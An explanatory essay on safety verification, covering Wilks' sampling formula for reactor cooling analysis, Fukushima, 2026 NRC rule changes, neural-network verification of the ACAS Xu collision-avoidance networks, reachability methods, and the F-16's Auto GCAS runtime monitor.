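In the realistic approach, the analyst gives every uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws a random value for each input, simulates the accident and records the peak temperature, then repeats this with new values. The analyst must work out how many runs are needed to support a claim of 95 per cent.

Let T be the temperature that 5 per cent of outcomes exceed. The analyst does not know T, but any single random run has a 95 per cent chance of landing below it. The chance that N independent runs all land below it is

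0.95^N

The chance that every run stays below T is 5.1 per cent for 58 runs and 4.85 per cent for 59, so with 59 runs the chance that at least one reaches T is just over 95 per cent. If the hottest of the 59 is below 2,200 °F, the analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of outcomes are below it. Nuclear engineers call this Wilks' formula, after the American statistician Samuel Wilks. It is the simplest case of a more general condition. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) applies that condition to sets computed from samples.

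The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the temperature curve or the number of inputs. Trying every combination of high and low values for 40 inputs would take about a trillion runs, but random sampling still takes 59. The argument also works for several limits at once if a run passes only when it meets every limit. In that case, 59 passes out of 59 support the same claim about all the limits together.

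The analyst no longer bounds the worst case. Up to 5 per cent of accidents may be hotter than the bound, and nothing in the calculation limits how much hotter. Covering a larger share of outcomes takes many more runs, and no number of runs covers them all. At the same confidence, covering 99 per cent takes 299 runs, 99.9 per cent takes 2,995, and 99.999 per cent takes about 300,000.

The result also depends on chance, so two teams with the same model will get different answers. The hottest of 59 runs lies on average at about the 98th percentile, but about one team in twenty will get a figure below T. A team that runs two batches and reports the cooler one raises its chance of reporting a figure below T to 9.5 per cent, so the number of runs has to be settled in advance.

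The most serious limitation is that both 95% figures depend on the distributions the analyst assumed. If the assumed range for decay heat is too narrow, all 59 runs share the error, and a thousand more would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. More runs also can't correct for an effect missing from the model, as crumbling fuel once was.

This route also partly supports the parity argument, because each run forecasts one possible accident and the verifier needs a model good enough to make that forecast. Under Appendix K, a crude model was acceptable as long as it overestimated temperatures. The tighter bound requires better prediction, although still not knowledge of which accident will happen.

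### A wave higher than the design allowed for

Neither approach protects a plant if its designers have underestimated the hazard. The original design of Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1. On 11 March 2011 the water rose to about 14 or 15 metres. Four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

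The earthquake that caused the tsunami had already cut the plant off from the grid. The reactors had shut down as intended, and diesel generators were powering the cooling systems. Then the water flooded nearly all the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Decay heat melted the fuel in three reactors, although the water had not broken any large cooling pipe.

Adding 20 per cent to the assumed decay heat makes little difference when cooling has stopped altogether. Assuming a single failure would not have helped either, because it presumes that the rest of the equipment still works, and the flood disabled almost all of it together. The shortfall was also too large for an ordinary margin to cover, since even a factor of 1.5 on the 5.7 metres would have given only 8.6 metres.

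TEPCO had better information by 2008, when its engineers calculated that a large earthquake off the coast could send water as high as 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked for further study and had built no defence against such a wave by 2011. The failure therefore lay partly in how the company responded to the estimate, which no bounding method can correct.

In March 2012 the NRC required American operators to reassess the hazards at their plants. The new earthquake estimates differed noticeably from the old ones at some sites, so a bound that was adequate when a plant received its licence may need recalculating even if nothing in the plant has changed.

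### The American rule in 2026

The rule in force in July 2026 still contained the 2,200 °F limit and both ways of showing compliance. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the NRC turned down two petitions from Mark Leyse, who argued from experiments on bundles of fuel rods that parts of the rules needed changing. In 2022 the NRC received a petition from Ralph Meyer to drop the temperature and oxidation limits.

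A much larger change began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. By early July 2026 the agency had proposed a 553-page package, as Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Part of it revives a 2010 draft that would divide pipe breaks into two classes at a *transition break size*.

To find the dividing line, the NRC had asked experts how often pipes of different sizes would break. On a cautious reading of their answers, breaks of 6 to 10 inches in pressurised-water reactors were expected about once in 100,000 reactor-years. The NRC then moved the line up slightly, to the largest pipe that joins the main cooling loop. Such pipes typically have an inside diameter of 10 or 11 inches, compared with about 30 inches for the main loop's own pipes.

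For breaks up to that size, operators would still have to show a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limits. For larger breaks, up to the complete severing of the largest pipe, they would still have to show that the plant could cope, but they could use best-estimate calculations with normal operating conditions and no allowance for uncertainty. They could also assume that grid power was available and that no safety equipment had failed independently, and count on equipment that does not meet safety-grade standards.

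For the largest breaks, then, the NRC would replace a bound with something close to a forecast and rely on the rarity of the accident instead. As a rough illustration, suppose that larger breaks happen once in 100,000 reactor-years. Under the 95 per cent standard, an accident hotter than calculated would happen at most once in 2 million reactor-years. If outcomes scatter evenly around a best estimate, half would be hotter than calculated, or one every 200,000 reactor-years. Many of those would still be below the limit, but the calculation would no longer show how many.

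The change is partly meant to let operators keep fuel in the reactor for longer, which makes the fuel more likely to crumble and escape. The NRC expects the new treatment of large breaks to remove or greatly reduce the calculated amount of escaping fuel, although the fuel would behave no differently in a given accident. Whether the new treatment is a reasonable correction of excessive pessimism depends on how rare large breaks are.

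The evidence for the original estimates of how often pipes break is fairly good, though indirect. Operating experience since 2005 suggests lower break frequencies than experience from 1970 to 2004, and new calculations of crack growth broadly support the estimates. However, the NRC went back to only two of the outside experts on the original panel. The estimates also assume that operators keep inspecting the pipes, and nobody knows how much they would change if inspections became less frequent. The proposal therefore requires operators who choose the new route to inspect a sample of welds in the largest pipes, much as airlines look for cracks in damage-tolerant structures.

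Other parts of the package extend the same reasoning to reactor accidents in general. ACRS, the NRC's independent advisory committee, describes the thresholds in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Events that may start at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would get the traditional conservative analysis. Those between that and once in a million reactor-years would get a realistic one, including a check for *cliff-edge effects*, where a slightly worse event has far worse consequences (water rising past the level of the generators, for example). Analysts could generally ignore anything rarer. The thresholds apply to a cautious upper estimate of each frequency, which helps, but Fukushima went wrong in estimating the frequency of rare natural events. The committee supports cutting excessive conservatism but warns that the drive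 to remove prescriptive rules could introduce new vulnerabilities.

The package would also let operators change some of their analysis methods without prior NRC review, if they run an approved programme for validating their models. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save a net $1.86 billion before discounting. The package was probably not yet final on 22 October 2026, when *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) described a different measure as the first major reactor rule completed under the president's order.

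## A neural collision-avoidance system checked with reachable sets

Reactor analysts often know which value of an input is the pessimistic one, since more decay heat always means hotter fuel. For a neural network, the pessimistic value isn't known in advance, because raising one input can increase some neurons' activations and decrease others'. A verifier therefore has to cover the whole range of every input at once. Researchers developed many of the methods for doing this on one example, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

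### A 2-gigabyte table in 45 small networks

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that tell aircraft how to avoid each other. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, chooses an advisory every second, either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers used dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes, to score every action in advance for every situation on a grid, and stored the scores in a lookup table.

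Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the table needs over 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate it, and together these fit into 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. It takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six layers of 50 neurons turn these into a score for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

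Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could have missed a bad advisory. (The 45 networks are an early research prototype, so a fault in them is not necessarily a fault in ACAS Xu itself.)

### Bounding a network's output

Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − 3b + 1), where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The total ranges from −2 (at a = 0, b = 1) to 3 (at a = 1, b = 0), so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3.

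*Interval propagation* repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer. It is about as cheap as running the network twice, but it ignores the fact that neurons share inputs. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 2, and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The true output lies between 0 and 1. The first neuron ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so interval propagation bounds their difference between −1 and 2. The output could reach 2 only if the first neuron were at its maximum, which happens only at x = 2, while the second was at zero, which happens only when x is at most 1.

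A *linear relaxation* keeps track of x by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. ReLU(x) never rises above the line (2/3)(x + 1), and ReLU(x − 1) never rises above (x + 1)/3. Neither neuron falls below zero or below its own total. Combining these gives

max(0, x) − (x + 1)/3 ≤ f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − max(0, x − 1)

The left side is smallest at x = 0, where it is −1/3, and the right side is largest at x = 1, where it is 4/3. The bound is now 1.67 wide instead of 3.

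Splitting the region at x = 1 makes the bound exact. If x is at most 1, the second neuron is off and f(x) = ReLU(x), which lies between 0 and 1. If x is above 1, both neurons are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. A verifier who needed the output to stay below 1.2 would have to reject this network after either of the first two calculations, but could approve it after one split.

Every neuron whose total might be positive or negative can double the number of cases to check, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10^90 cases. Modern tools limit this growth with *branch and bound*. They start with a bound that is quick to compute, split only where it is too loose, and discard each piece as soon as its bound is tight enough to give an answer.

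### Ten properties and ten days of computing

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then corrects the mismatch. It considers the neuron's on and off states separately only if that neuron has needed several corrections. Fixing about a tenth of the neurons as on or off often settled all the others.

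They checked ten properties. The table shows six of them.

| Situation | What should hold | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Held on 41, unfinished on 4 | 110 hours |
| The same | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 8 hours |
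| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The 35 failures came from a fault in the property. The networks tend to repeat their last advisory, even for a distant intruder, and the researchers judged this acceptable. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and they planned to correct it by retraining.

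Checking all ten properties took about ten days of computing, not counting the unfinished cases. The time depended heavily on the size of the region being checked. In one test of whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory, Reluplex took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing how to build a network that encodes any puzzle of a standard type called 3-SAT. Such a puzzle consists of clauses, each with three statements of which at least one must be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can compute

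y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. With n clauses, the sum of these values can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly bound every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the puzzle's size. The proof concerns the hardest networks and leaves open how hard a given one is, which limits what it can do for the parity argument.

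Nine years later, three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu property and network within a limit of 116 seconds each, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). These included the two cases in the table that Reluplex left unfinished.

The tools that produce these proofs can be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its makers acknowledged that its results were therefore not strictly sound. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof, or certificate, whenever a tool reports that no violation exists.

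### From single advisories to whole encounters

A network can satisfy all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each property covers only one advisory at a time. Safety depends on how a long series of advisories interacts with the motion of both aircraft. Engineers call the combination of a controller and the machine it controls a *closed loop*.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, checked the closed-loop behavior of two simplified systems modelled on ACAS X. One gives climb and descend advisories, and the other gives turn advisories. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a network verifier to list every advisory the networks could give anywhere in each cell. Then they marked the cells at the edge of sensor range, where encounters begin, and calculated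 where the aircraft could be one second later under any listed advisory. They marked every cell this region touched and repeated the step. If the marked set stops changing before it includes a near miss, the system is safe for all future time.

Checking the vertical system took 653,600 cells, 52.5 million verifier queries and 5.5 processor-hours. Against an intruder in level flight, the system was safe even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared. At a difference of 6, the method could no longer prove safety, though this may only be because its bounds are loose. With a pilot who responded up to three seconds late, the marked set included near misses, because the networks kept reversing their advice. With a rule against reversing more than once, the method could again prove the system safe.

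The horizontal system was much harder to verify. The proof took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion questions and 227 processor-hours, even with the speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, more than twice the 500 feet that counts as a near miss. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly, but it succeeded after Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to raise more alerts. It failed again when they tried equal speeds, because accumulated over-approximation let the calculated intruder get closer than a real one could.

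### Collisions in the early prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the 45 networks themselves. To make the system's task easy, they assumed that its sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

They rounded the state of the encounter to a grid before feeding it to the networks. This left only finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could run the networks on them, and there was no need to analyse the inside of the networks. They divided all possible near misses into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, second by second, to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft out of range.

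The search usually found such an encounter within a minute, and replaying it on the original networks without rounding produced the same near miss. In one case, a fast intruder was behind the drone. The drone was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back.

Safety depended heavily on speed. If the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe. The proof took 32 minutes and checked 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found a near miss with the original networks. The proof doesn't cover those networks, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly with the rounded version. Rounding makes the networks behave like a large lookup table again, but they use little memory.

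Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and the fastest drone in any near miss flew at 452 feet per second. The backward search found a near miss with the drone flying at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft could start at different altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million simulations averaged only 0.07 near misses.

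### Why boxes grow

Julian and Kochenderfer's trouble with equal speeds comes from a general problem called the *wrapping effect*. Their method encloses the possible positions in upright boxes at every step. These positions are measured from a drone that may be turning, and enclosing a turning shape in upright boxes adds positions that the system can never reach. The next step then treats them as reachable.

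When a square with sides of length 1 rotates by 45 degrees, its width becomes the length of its diagonal, so the smallest upright box around it has sides of √2. The method keeps only this box and rotates it by another 45 degrees at the next step, which requires a new upright box with sides of √2 × √2 = 2. The actual square has by then turned 90 degrees and would fit in an upright box with sides of 1.

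| Steps | Total rotation | Width of the box the square needs | Width of the computed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 90° | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 180° | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 360° | 1 | 16 |

After one full turn, the computed box is 16 times too wide and has 256 times the area. After two turns, it is 256 times too wide. Smaller steps make this worse. Each rotation by an angle θ below 90 degrees multiplies the width by cos θ + sin θ, so 360 steps of one degree multiply it by about 480. The system is perfectly predictable, and all of the growth comes from using a box to enclose the set.

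Julian and Kochenderfer used many small cells to limit the space added at each step. But the number of cells, and so the amount of computation, grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion.

### Shapes that can turn and bend

A *zonotope* avoids the problem for rotations. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, …, called generators, and contains every point

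c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …

where each β lies between −1 and 1. The square has its centre at the origin and the generators (½, 0) and (0, ½). To rotate it, the computer rotates the two generators. After eight steps they are back where they began, and the set has not grown at all. The same holds for any linear motion, in any number of dimensions.

Aircraft dynamics and neural networks are not linear, so the computer approximates each curved step and adds the approximation error as more generators. The list of generators grows until the computer merges some of them into a simpler shape, usually a box, which brings back a little wrapping. Zonotopes are also convex, so they fit curved sets badly.

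*Polynomial zonotopes* multiply the β factors together as well as adding them, so they can represent curved sets. For example, they can represent the arc formed by the points (β, β²) exactly. But a polynomial of degree four has up to 210 terms in 6 variables and 1,820 in 12, so tools have to limit the degree and enclose the terms they drop.

The choice of polynomial can matter more than its degree. Most tools use Taylor expansions, which are very accurate near one point but can be very inaccurate across a wide set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. The Chebyshev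 enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide. For some closed loops, switching to Chebyshev polynomials changed the verification result from "unknown" to "proven". The switch makes no difference for systems whose equations are already polynomials.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* dispenses with shapes and treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe region, counted as negative inside it. The computer starts with V₀ = l and repeats

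V_{k+1}(x) = min( l(x), max over controls of min over disturbances of V_k(x′) )

where x′ is the next state. V_k(x) is then the closest approach to danger that the disturbance can force within k steps, however well the controller plays. The states where V stays positive form the largest possible safety envelope, apart from errors due to the grid, and the calculation also yields the control to use in each of them. It is a close relative of the calculation behind the ACAS table, with a worst case in place of probabilities, and it has the same weakness: the grid becomes unmanageable beyond about five or six variables.

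Engineers can train a network to approximate V and then use a network verifier to check whether the network defines a valid envelope. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such checks, for control tasks with two to six variables. Three tools settled all 12, and half of the checks failed. A learned envelope may look plausible and still be wrong, but a verifier can detect the error without an explanation of how the network produced the envelope.

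### Sampling instead of covering

Sampling scales much better with the number of variables. The analyst draws random starting states and disturbances, simulates each run and fits a set around the end points. If a learned model supplies the set and 59 new runs all end inside it, those runs support the same 95 per cent claim as in the reactor analysis.

An analyst who fits the set to the runs themselves needs more of them, because the set then follows the accidents of the sample. For an upright box in n dimensions fitted around N end points, the more general condition is

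Σ C(N, i) · 0.05^i · 0.95^(N−i) ≤ 0.05, summed over i from 0 to 2n − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, and 2n is the number of faces of the box. Six variables need 361 runs and twelve need about 650. Doubling the number of variables therefore less than doubles the work, whereas on a grid it squares the number of cells.

The guarantee is much weaker and has the same limits as in the reactor analysis. In Bak and Tran's simulations with differing altitudes, near misses occurred about once in 21 million runs, so a set with 95 per cent coverage could leave out all of them. An analyst would need about 64 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

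### How large a system tools can bound in 2026

Tools can now bound the outputs of single networks with millions of parameters, but usually only over very small input regions. The table gives the best VNN-COMP 2026 result on each of four sets of problems. A tool settles a problem by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Region | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
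| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Wide ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Learned safety envelopes | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

(The makers of the last set had removed the images that a basic method could already verify.)

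Competition between tools has helped. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 8 teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and a year later there were 13 tools. One newcomer, Vibecheck, finished second with no recorded wrong answers. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI system wrote much of its code.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories. It labels 83.5 per cent of them correctly, where ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a tool could prove that the network would still give the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes four times as large labelled 57 per cent correctly,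 and 35 per cent had such a proof.

Certifying language models remains largely out of reach. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to bound the next word that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and tiny by current standards, predicts when its internal inputs change slightly. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it wrongly approved some cases. With a factor of 2, it made no wrong approvals in 450 test cases, some of which used a smaller model, but the approval rate at one size of change fell from 54 to 40 per cent. Because the evidence for the factor comes from sampling, the result is closer to a well-tested safety factor than to a sound bound.

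For closed loops, the number of state variables matters as much as the size of the network. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for reachability tools, has a set of 12 problems with neural controllers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the 2025 set to test a new tool, CLIPPER. CLIPPER solved a 12-variable airplane problem and a 6-variable problem of controlling a craft's orientation. The established tool CORA left both undecided, and another tool, immrax, solved both but took four to six times as long as CLIPPER. The tests divided time into steps, so the proofs do not cover what happens between steps. A dozen variables is enough to describe the motion of one aircraft, but each additional aircraft in an encounter adds its own position, speed and heading.

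## A fighter jet that takes over from its pilot at the last moment

Reachability tools try to cover every situation a controller could meet before anyone switches it on, and each extra variable makes that harder. A runtime monitor has less to cover because it deals only with the machine's current state. The F-16 fighter has carried one since late 2014, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and hands control back to the pilot.

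Pilots crash undamaged fighters because they lose track of which way is up, fix their attention on a target, or pass out when a hard turn drains blood from their brains. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of this kind account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA for nearly thirty years to develop Auto GCAS, a system that takes over from the pilot at the last moment to prevent such crashes.

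### One manoeuvre, recalculated throughout the flight

The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights, and its navigation unit supplies position and speed. While the pilot flies, the system repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads the terrain heights around the aircraft and along its projected path.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began its standard recovery now, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g.
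3. It compares that path with the terrain, raised by a safety buffer.
4. If the path stays clear, the system does nothing. If the path touches the raised terrain, the system takes control and flies the recovery.
5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a recorded voice called "pull up" and the instructor shouted over the radio from another jet. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the system had recovered the aircraft.

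The system calculates only whether the standard recovery would still work. It doesn't account for what the pilot intends or is able to do, so it treats a dive at a target the same way whether the pilot is a second away from pulling out or unconscious.

Auto GCAS predicts only its own manoeuvre, whereas the parity argument assumes that a verifier has to predict the generator's plan. Engineers chose the manoeuvre partly because it is easy to predict, and the system simulates the same few seconds of flight whether the pilot is a beginner or an expert.

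Auto GCAS simulates the recovery from the jet's present state to check whether that state is inside the safety envelope. It does not compute the whole envelope in advance, as the Hamilton–Jacobi method does, and a single simulation remains computationally feasible with many variables.

Relying on a single manoeuvre makes the envelope smaller, because it contains only the states from which that manoeuvre works. A pilot could turn away from some mountains that are too close to climb over, but the F-16 system uses only the straight pull-up. Hobbs and colleagues mention experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft that can choose from three or more manoeuvres. A related system for avoiding other aircraft can choose from nine. A monitor with several options can wait until only one would still work.

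### How high the trigger has to be

A simplified calculation shows where the system must step in. Suppose that the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots). At 5 g the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight in lift. Gravity cancels one of the five at the bottom of the pull-up, which leaves four to bend the path upwards. The path is then roughly a circle of radius

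R = v²/(4g) = 250²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m

and the height lost before the aircraft is level is

R × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 m

The pull-up takes a little over three seconds, but it cannot begin immediately because the aircraft may have to roll upright first and the lift takes time to build. During each second of delay, the aircraft descends 250 × sin 30° = 125 m. This example also allows 30 m for map error and 15 m for navigation error. The table gives the resulting trigger height for three dives at the same speed, with one second of delay.

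| Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in the delay | Allowance for errors | Trigger height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 54 m | 65 m | 45 m | 164 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 125 m | 45 m | 383 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 217 m | 45 m | 1,058 m |

A fixed minimum height would have to leave enough room to pull out of the steepest dive it covered. If that dive were 60 degrees, no pilot could fly below 1,058 m, and low-level training would be impossible. A limit that depends on the aircraft's current state lets a pilot descend to 164 m in a shallow dive, or to 45 m in level flight over flat ground.

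The formula assumes constant speed, so it underestimates the height needed. If thrust balances drag, gravity speeds the aircraft up on the way down, and pulling out of a 30-degree dive takes 217 m instead of 213. At 60 degrees the difference is about 50 m, which is more than the allowance for errors. A real system therefore needs a good model of how the aircraft performs, but not of how the pilot flies it.

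### Why preventing crashes comes third

The developers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To do no harm, the system must never push the aircraft out of controlled flight or past the pilot's physical limits. To avoid interfering, it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and hold close formation without interruption. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks preventing needless activations above recovering the aircraft.

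This order makes sense because Auto GCAS rejects a flight path by making a violent manoeuvre, which could itself cause an accident while the aircraft is refuelling from a tanker or flying close to another jet. A verifier that rejects a wing doesn't create this risk, because the aircraft stays on the ground.

Pilots can also switch the system off, and one predicted during its development that a single false activation would probably lead them to do so. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. If needless activations led more than about 8 per cent of pilots to fly with it off, a less sensitive version that could prevent only 90 per cent, but that every pilot left on, would prevent more crashes.

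To decide which activations were nuisances, the developers needed to know when a competent pilot would pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The developers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would scrape the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. An activation with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

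The criterion measures looseness in seconds. In the example above, the 45 m allowance for errors makes the system act 0.36 seconds early in a 30-degree dive, which no pilot would mind. In a 5-degree dive the aircraft descends at only 22 metres per second, so the same allowance makes the system act 2.1 seconds early, which is a nuisance. A buffer that suits steep dives can therefore be too loose for low flying. For this reason, the real system has a normal setting and another with smaller buffers and less protection. Its requirements also cover the accuracy of the terrain map.

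Auto GCAS is not strictly sound, because it ranks crash prevention third. Its requirements forbid it to activate during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow or its nose too high relative to the airflow, or when equipment it depends on has failed. Crashes can happen in these conditions. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, so the system cannot stop a pilot who wants to crash.

### Aircraft saved and lost

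By May 2016, the US Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with four saves. After a save in July 2020, AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin's undated tally is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

Two of the F-16 saves happened over Nevada, where the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (roughly 800 and 1,200 m) above the ground, according to Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*. These heights are similar to the trigger height for the 60-degree dive in the table. Both pilots had passed out. They came round during the pull-up and helped complete it, but the Air Force still credits the system with saving their lives.

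More air forces are adopting it. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s, Maariv reported on 2 December 2026 in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

Before the system entered service, test pilots triggered 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By the reasoning behind the reactor analysts' 59 runs, the failure rate would be below 0.18 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This holds only if the tests resemble the emergencies pilots face, but the tests started with working equipment.

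The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the crash of an F-16C in South Korea on 6 May 2023. About 11 seconds after take-off, the jet lost part of its electrical power in cloud, and its navigation unit stopped supplying valid data. The pilot's main artificial horizon kept moving but showed the wrong attitude, with no failure warning, and it disagreed with the standby instrument. The pilot became disoriented, came out of the cloud too low to recover, and ejected 710 feet above the ground with minor injuries. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had shut down because it depended on the same navigation data.

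Shutting down was the right response to bad data, because with the wrong orientation data the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But the power failure misled the pilot and disabled the monitor at the same time, just as the flood at Fukushima disabled equipment that was supposed to fail independently. In December 2023, another F-16C from the same wing crashed in bad weather after its navigation unit failed, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. Auto GCAS presumably lost its data in that crash too.

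It also does not prevent mid-air collisions, which cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. AFRL has flight-tested a combined system for both dangers, but the aircraft must exchange positions over a fast encrypted data link, and AFRL had no suitable link for operational use.

A version that NASA designed for light aircraft shows how often such a system can activate without need. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) tested it in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, where it prevented 98.5 per cent of crashes. The researchers then checked it against recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have activated needlessly on over 30 per cent of them, mostly near airports, which is at least one interrupted flight for roughly every 75 minutes of flying. The 98.5 per cent figure does not reflect these false activations, because a system that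 pulled up constantly would also prevent most crashes. The researchers concluded that the system needed further tuning.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, in which a runtime monitor switches between an untrusted controller that performs well and a fallback controller that engineers can verify. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed this design in 1994 as a safe way to test complex new controllers on machines where a fault would be dangerous. In 1998, Danbing Seto and colleagues used it to update control software while the machine was running.

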